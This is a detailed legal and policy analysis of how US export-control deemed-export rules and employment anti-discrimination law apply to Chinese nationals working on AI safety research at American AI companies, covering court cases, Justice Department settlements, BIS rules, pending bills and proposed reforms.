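Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, the country a person or their ancestors came from. It covers employers with at least 15 employees and protects people on temporary visas as well as citizens. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says it applies to all aspects of employment, not only hiring and firing. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer has to show some harm, but not significant harm. A researcher whose company moved her to a duller project at the same pay might have a claim if the company did it because she is from China.

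In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court distinguished citizenship from national origin. It allowed a company to refuse to hire noncitizens, but said that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

Under Title VII's national-security exception, an employer may exclude someone from a job or its workplace if the person has not met a requirement that the government imposes under a national security program based on a statute or executive order. Security clearances are the standard example. An EAR license requirement might also qualify, but a company's own worries about China would not.

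A much older law, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, gives everyone in the country the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. It covers discrimination based on race, ancestry or ethnicity. Many courts have also applied it to discrimination against noncitizens, though judges have disagreed about how far this applies to private employers. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that § 1981 protects US citizens when a company passes them over for visa holders. Employees can sue under the law without first going to a government agency, and Title VII's caps on damages don't apply.

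California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also bans discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin. It makes an exception for "applicable security regulations established by the United States", which could cover a real EAR license requirement. But the state's employment regulations forbid employers to ask about immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it, and the EAR are not immigration law. A San Francisco company that asks about immigration status to comply with export rules can point to the exception for security regulations, and argue that federal law prevails where it can't obey both federal and state law. Its case is stronger for H-1B workers, because immigration authorities require the export certification on Form I-129.

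The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story, says that federal and California law stop OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality. That is a fair summary for national origin, but it overstates the protection § 1324b gives people on temporary visas.

### The 2023 guidance and the General Motors settlement

On April 18, 2023, the Justice Department announced a settlement with General Motors over how the company had checked whether new hires needed export authorization. Until at least September 2021, General Motors had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, though it had no export-control reason to ask for one.

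General Motors had also combined the export check with Form I-9, which employers use to verify that a new hire may work in the United States. Workers can choose which of the accepted documents to show for the I-9, but from at least July 2019 until May 2021 the company required noncitizens to show specific ones. It agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring.

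The department published a fact sheet for employers the same day. The current version, the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), explains that the EAR contain no hiring requirements, so an employer can't cite them as a reason to limit a job to US citizens. It advises employers to:

- Check export status only for people whose positions require work with controlled items.
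- Tell those people why the company is asking.
- Make clear that green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum need no authorization.
- Keep the export documents apart from the I-9 records, and write nothing about export controls on the I-9.

People on a safety team change projects, so an interpretability researcher may need no export-control check when she joins but need one a year later, when she moves to biology testing. The company can ask about her citizenship then, and doesn't have to collect everyone's in advance.

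### The SpaceX case

The Justice Department's most ambitious case on this subject, against SpaceX, ended without a ruling on the merits. In August 2023 the department accused the company of discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs, and of refusing to hire them, from at least September 2018 to May 2022. The jobs included cooks and baristas as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX had said publicly that export law allowed it to hire only US citizens and green card holders.

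SpaceX denied wrongdoing. In a November 2023 court filing, it said export law puts "strict limitations on whom it can employ", according to General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the EAR, which treat refugees and people granted asylum like green card holders.

The case stalled over a different issue. The department had brought it before one of its own administrative judges. SpaceX persuaded a federal court in Texas to halt the case by arguing that the way those judges are appointed and supervised was likely unconstitutional. The proceedings were on hold for more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025).

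In February 2025, under the Trump administration, the department asked to drop the complaint. The judge dismissed it with prejudice on February 24, which means the department can't bring the same claims again. The Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*, 2025), so no court decided whether SpaceX had misread export law.

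### The department's position in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department kept its guidance when it dropped the SpaceX case. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* summarizes two matters that involved the guidance. In January 2026 a staffing company in Florida agreed to train its staff with the export-control fact sheet. In March a Miami manufacturer agreed to correct its descriptions of who counts as a US person, after investigators found that its export procedures could lead to violations of § 1324b.

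The Justice Department's larger cases now concern employers that favor visa holders over American workers. It relaunched an initiative against this practice in 2025. In April 2026 the staffing firm Compunnel agreed to pay $313,420 because some of its job ads had excluded US citizens and permanent residents, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*. Instacart settled similar allegations for $5 million in October (ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026)).

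In August 2026, OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle a discrimination case involving fewer than ten positions, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. The companies were sponsoring foreign workers for green cards, which requires an employer to look for qualified US workers first. Investigators found that OpenAI had kept the jobs off its careers website, required paper applications by mail, and advertised on the radio late at night. OpenAI denied the allegations, HR Dive reports.

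A company may sponsor a Chinese researcher for a green card partly so that it no longer needs export licenses for her. To do so, it has to run a genuine search for candidates for the job, and it may find a qualified American.

A Chinese visa holder whose company bars her from safety research is unlikely to get much help from the initiative. She would probably have to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, or sue under § 1981 or California law.

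### What an employer may do

Suppose an AI company is hiring a biologist to grade the controlled toxin answers from the earlier licensing example.

The company can say in the advertisement that the job involves export-controlled information and that some hires may need government authorization. It should not write "US citizens only" or "no Chinese nationals".

The fact sheet doesn't specify when to ask about status. Waiting until after making an offer is safer, because a rejected applicant then can't argue that she was rejected because of her answer. The company should ask everyone it hires for this work, whatever their name or accent, whether they belong to any of the groups that need no authorization. If the new biologist says she has a green card, the company can ask for proof but has no reason to ask about her citizenship. If she is a foreign person, it also needs to ask for her most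 recent citizenship or permanent residency. The company files the answers separately from her I-9.

If she is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, the company can apply for a license and give her other work while BIS decides. One law firm, in an article on JD Supra, interprets the department's position to mean that it expects employers to allow a reasonable time for licensing. That expectation is not in the fact sheet, and § 1324b does not protect her if the company withdraws the offer because of her citizenship. Title VII might protect her if the company waits for licenses for other foreign hires but not for Chinese ones.

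The company can also reassign her if BIS refuses the license or the test can't wait. Its position is strongest if it withholds only the controlled answers, keeps her pay and prospects the same, and records which license requirement it is following. It also has to treat other nationalities consistently. A Brazilian colleague would need a license for the same answers, because Brazil is outside the Australia Group too. If the company showed him the answers without a license, it would violate the EAR and give her good evidence of discrimination.

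An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 temporarily widens what a company may ask. While the order was in force, Anthropic had a legal reason to find out whether anyone working with the two models was a foreign person, even if their projects involved nothing on the control list.

### A ban on Chinese nationals seeing safety research

Suppose the company bars Chinese citizens from seeing any unpublished safety research. Nearly all of that research is EAR99, and the company has received no letter from Commerce, so it can't say that export law requires the ban. Its legal risk depends on whom the ban affects.

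| Person excluded | Could any safety work need an export license? | Most likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | § 1324b if the ban costs her a job, and otherwise Title VII, § 1981 or California law |
| Chinese citizen granted asylum | No | The same |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes, if the material is controlled for China | Title VII, § 1981 or California law |
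| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa, if managers apply the ban to him | Yes, if the material is controlled for Canada | Title VII or California law, since the company has excluded him for his birthplace |

The H-1B holder's case is the most uncertain. The company would cite *Espinoza* and argue that the ban is based on citizenship, not national origin. It could add that Chinese Americans work on the same research, much as the employer in *Espinoza* pointed out that most of its workforce was of Mexican ancestry. But that employer excluded all noncitizens, while this company would exclude only Chinese citizens and allow Canadians and Indians. Almost everyone affected would be of Chinese origin, so a court could well find that the ban has the effect *Espinoza* prohibits. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI company.

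According to JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, the department also objects in its hiring guidance to simple, overly broad solutions such as hiring only US persons, and expects employers to combine fair hiring with suitable controls on technology.

#### The security argument

The case for a ban is that the control list is a poor guide to what a foreign government would want to steal, and that a company can't undo a theft once the files are in China. An unpublished account of how to defeat a model's safeguards may be EAR99 and still be very useful to an attacker. Linwei Ding had legitimate access to the Google files he stole, and BIS described the person arrested in that case as a Chinese national.

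An honest employee with good references could also be a risk, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist intelligence work and officials there can put pressure on the employee's relatives. The companies take espionage seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the chief executive of the security firm Strider, who says states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

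These are good reasons to restrict some research, but they don't give the company a legal exception. Title VII's national-security exception depends on a government requirement. The act also allows an employer to select by national origin where national origin is a genuine qualification for the job, but courts read that exception narrowly. A company that believes the danger is grave enough can take its evidence to the Commerce Department, which can impose a license requirement. If it does, the company would be following federal law instead of its own judgment about a nationality.

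A ban would also be less effective than it seems. It would not stop thieves from other countries, and officials in China could still threaten the parents of green card holders and American citizens. Extending the ban to those employees would make it even harder to defend in court.

Excluding Chinese nationals could seriously harm American companies, because many top AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees in China. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025) says that most AI talent with PhDs in the United States is foreign-born. Simon (2026), writing mainly about universities, argues that excluding people by nationality shrinks American research capacity and pushes talent elsewhere. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times in 2024 that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle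 the risks.

Just Security recommends vetting people according to risk instead of excluding them. For the most dangerous findings, such as an unfixed way around a public model's safeguards, a company can also limit access to a few named people whose jobs require it. It can check everyone with that access for undisclosed outside work, a check that would have been relevant to Ding. If it checks only Chinese staff, they could bring much the same claims as they could over a ban.

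## Proposals to widen or narrow the rule

Since 2004, auditors, advisers and members of Congress have proposed changing who or what the deemed-export rule covers. The rule still assigns people to countries by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The control list has changed far more often, so unpublished safety research is most likely to start needing licenses through a new entry on that list.

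### Earlier attempts

#### Country of birth

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended treating a release as an export to the country where the foreign person was born. The Canadian employee from Chengdu in the earlier example would then have counted as Chinese. A Chinese-born green card holder would still have been exempt, because BIS did not count permanent residents as foreign nationals.

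BIS received 311 comments. Nearly all those on this proposal opposed it, according to the bureau's reply in the Federal Register (2006). Companies warned that sorting staff by birthplace could break anti-discrimination and privacy laws, and many commenters said the inspector general had no evidence that the change would improve security. BIS kept its test, reasoning that people show allegiance to a country by becoming citizens or permanent residents, not by being born there.

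The inspector general also wanted BIS to change "and" to "or" in the definition of "use" technology. BIS refused because the change could have required a license for a foreign employee who merely operated a controlled machine.

#### The 2007 advisory committee

The scale of the response led BIS to set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, an outside group chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. Its report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. Three companies had filed 54 percent of recent license applications, and many other organizations seemed not to know the rule existed.

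The committee wanted the government to control fewer technologies but examine the people receiving them more closely. Outside experts would review the list every year, and anyone who wanted to keep an item on it would have to justify it. In judging a person's loyalties, the government would consider her country of birth, earlier residences and past activities as well as her citizenship. The government would have 30 days to object or ask for more time. Companies that qualified as "trusted entities" could share less sensitive technology internally without a license for each employee.

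Little came of the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's recommendations. In February 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *U.S. Commerce Department Announces Steps to Implement Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008) that it had begun considering them with other departments. The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008) reports that twelve business groups questioned whether the ideas were practical. In May, BIS asked in the Federal Register (2008) for comments on the shorter list and the broader loyalty test, and announced another committee to advise it on emerging technologies.

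The trusted-entity idea became a proposed license exception for transfers within a company, including to employees. According to Baker Donelson's *Year End Review of Export Control Issues*, most exporters thought the proposal was too cumbersome to offer much relief. BIS never finalized it.

#### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

In November 2018, a few months after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, BIS published 14 categories of technology that it might control as "emerging". One was AI, with broad examples such as deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing. Controls on the whole category would have covered most of an AI company's work, including its safety research. But BIS was only asking for comments, and the notice did not require anyone to get a license.

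No general control on AI methods followed. BIS restricted one kind of AI software in January 2020, but Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) stressed that the restriction did not result from the emerging-technology review, which was still under way. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later called the restriction "consistent with" the act's section on emerging technology, but that wording does not establish that the review produced it. The 2025 control on model weights was much broader, but it did not cover training methods.

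### How the government could control unpublished methods

The usual way to widen the rule is to add a new ECCN. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, points out that the legal authority behind the AI Diffusion Rule outlasted the rule. BIS could therefore add an ECCN for training methods without new authority from Congress. Cremean argues that courts would probably defer to BIS.

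A new control-list entry would cover employees unless BIS excluded them. Chinese staff can read advanced chip designs without a license only because BIS excluded deemed exports from that control.

BIS can act faster with a temporary entry in its 0Y521 series, where the Y stands for the type of item. An unpublished AI method would be technology, so it would go under 0E521. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regional stability* section, Commerce must find, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control.

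A temporary entry expires after a year, and the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS has moved it to another ECCN or extended the entry. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. After that, BIS can extend it only if the head of BIS determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. The provision has no exclusion for deemed exports, so a company would need a license to show a method listed under 0E521 to a Chinese or French employee.

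The 2020 software restriction was a temporary entry of this kind, 0D521. It covered programs for training a type of neural network to analyze satellite images and similar data. Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) limited it to software with several specific features, including a graphical user interface. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*, BIS then extended the entry through January 5, 2023, which used up both ordinary extensions. An exporter could check a program for the listed features, but it would be harder to write such a description for a technique that makes a model more honest.

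Congress could also impose a control by statute, and Commerce can restrict one company at a time by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

### Bills in Congress

No bill aimed specifically at Chinese nationals working for AI companies appears to have passed either chamber of Congress by December 2026. Three broader bills could have affected these workers.

- **The ENFORCE Act** (2024) would have given Commerce clearer power to control AI systems that pose serious security risks, and to require licenses for Americans' work on them. The Export Control Reform Act counts releases to foreign persons in the United States as exports, so Commerce could have used the new power to restrict foreign staff, though the bill did not order it to. A House committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it expired in January 2025 without a vote of the full House.
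- **The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act**, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, would ban exports of AI technology to China. If "export" has its usual meaning in export law, an American company could not show unpublished AI research to a Chinese employee at all, because the ban has no licensing process to fall back on. The bill does not appear to have advanced.
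- **The Remote Access Security Act**, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items over a network. The Senate does not appear to have passed it.

The Remote Access Security Act could matter to safety researchers because many of them run experiments on remote servers without receiving the weights. BIS does not currently treat such remote use as a release. If BIS applied the Act's new power to people inside the United States, a Chinese researcher in San Francisco might need a license to run her experiments on listed chips in a Texas data center. The November 2026 data-center rule already restricts some remote use of chips, but it concerns supplying computing power to Chinese companies, not employees.

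The last two bills will expire on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, unless they become law first.

A House committee has also proposed that BIS adopt a policy of denying all exports to China of items controlled for national security, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*. BIS could make this change without a new law. Its licensing policy for exports of a technology also applies to deemed exports, so a license to share such technology with a Chinese engineer would be unlikely. The change would not affect research classified as EAR99.

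### Should the rule cover more AI research?

#### What people can carry in their heads

Supporters of a wider rule can point out that an engineer who understands a training method can take it to Shanghai without copying a file, so the company's logs will show nothing unusual. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a model can do with a given amount of computing. A secret method could therefore partly make up for the advanced chips that China can't buy, yet BIS controls the chips and not the method.

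A deemed-export license doesn't stop people from remembering a method and passing it on. If BIS grants the license, the Chinese engineer learns the method and signs a promise not to share it. If BIS refuses, she doesn't get access, but her American colleagues can still remember the method and share it.

BIS could instead list the method but exempt deemed exports, as it has done for advanced chips. Taking the method to China without a license would then be illegal for people of any nationality, but the company could still share it with all its staff in California. This would deter some people, though prosecutors would struggle to prove what someone had explained in a conversation in Shanghai.

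Model weights are valuable too, but nobody can memorize hundreds of billions of numbers, so a company can protect them by guarding the file. The risk of insider theft is a good reason to give fewer people access, but not to exclude only Chinese nationals.

#### Pressure from the Chinese government

The best argument for a rule based on nationality is that China can pressure even an honest researcher through its intelligence law and threats to relatives.

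The deemed-export rule is poorly suited to this danger. A Chinese citizen with a green card faces the same pressure, but the rule lets companies show her anything on the control list. Adding AI methods to the list would not change that. The 2007 committee noticed a similar problem with people who change citizenship. The rule treats someone who grew up in Iran and recently became a British citizen as British, the same as someone who moved to Britain as a baby.

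The committee proposed assessing each person individually. This might identify real risks better than screening by citizenship, but the government would have to investigate far more people, and BIS already takes about two months to process a license application.

#### Thieves of other nationalities

Opponents of a wider rule can cite the committee's remark that most of the export-violation cases it knew of involved US citizens. The remark is weak evidence about who steals research from AI companies, because it covered export violations of every type and Americans presumably handle most American exports. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, was a Chinese national.

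Nationality could be relevant to the risk and still be a poor basis for an export control. Even if Chinese employees were more likely than others to face pressure from Beijing, a license requirement for them would not stop an American from selling secrets for money.

#### Losing researchers

When the government restricted advanced chips in 2022, BIS and the other departments involved excluded deemed exports because they decided that the security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would take the technology to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that this exclusion could help China's military obtain the technology anyway.

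BIS then asked the public about the exclusion. Most commenters supported it, saying a license requirement would make recruitment harder, force companies to take experienced people off their work and disrupt long-term projects. BIS kept the exclusion. In 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not object to that decision but criticized BIS for having no plan to reduce the risk.

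Many of these commenters had an interest in the outcome, and their claims were predictions. But AI companies have even more reason to worry, because many of their top researchers come from China. A wider rule would mainly affect newer arrivals, who are the least likely to have green cards. If their company excludes them from its best projects, they can return to China and work for a competitor, taking what they have learned with them.

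Supporters could reply that BIS can protect existing staff, as it did for some foreign employees in its 2024 controls on quantum and transistor technology. That would reduce the immediate disruption, but it would not help companies recruit students who are choosing between the United States and China, because the protection would not cover new hires.

#### Defining an AI method

BIS could define the most powerful models by the number of operations used to train them, but there is no similar number for alignment methods. A control on "techniques for training advanced AI systems" would cover nearly every project at an AI company. If the rule instead described one technique in detail, engineers could probably avoid it by changing a step.

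Asking companies for help might not produce a shorter control list. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee recounts that when the government once asked industry to suggest one, the proposals ran to more than 600 pages because no company would accept that its own technology wasn't critical.

#### Slower safety work

A license requirement on unpublished methods would delay safety research most where the findings are sensitive. A team with a harmless result could avoid the requirement by deciding to publish, but everyone in China could then read it. A team that has found a new way around a model's safeguards can't responsibly publish it before there is a fix. Its Chinese members would have to stop work for perhaps two months, or the company would have to replace them, and the flaw would remain in the meantime.

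Supporters might accept the delay for a finding that would be very useful to an attacker, but a company can restrict access to a few named people on the day of the discovery. That is faster than getting a license and harder for an American thief to get around.

BIS could reasonably list a few things it can define clearly, such as the weights of the most powerful closed models, especially with an exemption for staff. The case for licensing Chinese employees' access to AI methods in general is weak, because companies would lose researchers they need and secrets could still leak in most of the ways they can now.

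### Narrower designs

#### An exemption for safety research

If BIS did control AI methods, it could exempt safety research, but much of this research also improves the product. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, including to an army. A company could therefore claim the exemption for almost any training project by calling it safety work.

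The cyber rules' exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is a better template than a general exemption because it depends on why people share the information. BIS could similarly exempt technology that staff share to find or correct dangerous behavior in a particular model. The exemption would cover an interpretability researcher investigating why a model lies, but not a team making the next model cheaper to train.

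#### Licenses for projects or companies

BIS could license a project, such as a six-month study of deception by AI models, instead of licensing each foreign person separately, and let the company add staff who meet stated conditions. This would suit safety teams, whose members often change projects. The company would still need to define the project's limits, which may be difficult because researchers can't always predict where their work will lead.

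The 2007 committee's trusted-entity proposal went further because approval would have covered all or part of an organization. It would have required everyone inside to sign a nondisclosure agreement and excluded technology with truly significant military consequences. The general license for quantum technology in General Order No. 6 already partly implements this idea by removing the need for individual applications.

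The failure of the 2008 proposal suggests that companies' use of such a license would depend on its conditions. A small evaluation company would not use it if qualifying took more effort than applying for ten individual licenses.

#### Security standards for everyone

BIS could also let companies share listed AI technology with all their staff if they met a security standard. The standard might require companies to log who opens sensitive files, check for undisclosed outside jobs, and have a second person approve access to model weights. Because these measures would apply equally to a Chinese visa holder, a green card holder and an American, they would avoid most of the discrimination problems that come with nationality rules.

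According to the committee, the United States was the only member of the international export-control groups that regulated deemed exports. The other members relied mainly on visa screening, intelligence and companies' protection of their own secrets.

The security standard would be hard to enforce, as the inspector general's criticism of BIS's oversight of chip companies suggests. Without inspections, it would be little better than the voluntary policies AI companies already have, so BIS would need inspectors who understand the companies' systems. It would still do the most of the three designs to prevent theft, because it covers the insiders that a nationality rule leaves out.

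### Restricting research under a treaty

Some researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would restrict AI research for a different reason. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research that moves toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms could otherwise make the training limit useless.

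Article VIII of the draft, on research, suggests that countries use existing regulatory frameworks. In the United States the deemed-export rule is an obvious candidate, since it already lets the government regulate explaining a technique to a colleague. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to another precedent, the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the start. The paper also proposes securing the algorithms and data that AI organizations now hold.

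The rule would need major changes to serve such a treaty. It applies only when the recipient is a foreign person, while the treaty would also stop Americans from doing the banned research. The rule also regulates sharing, so it doesn't cover a researcher who makes a dangerous discovery alone. And it restricts Chinese nationals' access to keep technology from China, which under the treaty would help enforce the ban.

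The definitions of technology and release could still be useful, as could the technology control plans in which companies record who may learn what. The agreement is meant to gain time for alignment research, but some of that research also makes models more capable, so a country would have to decide which of it to allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. BIS would need something similar, because it cannot monitor conversations between colleagues.
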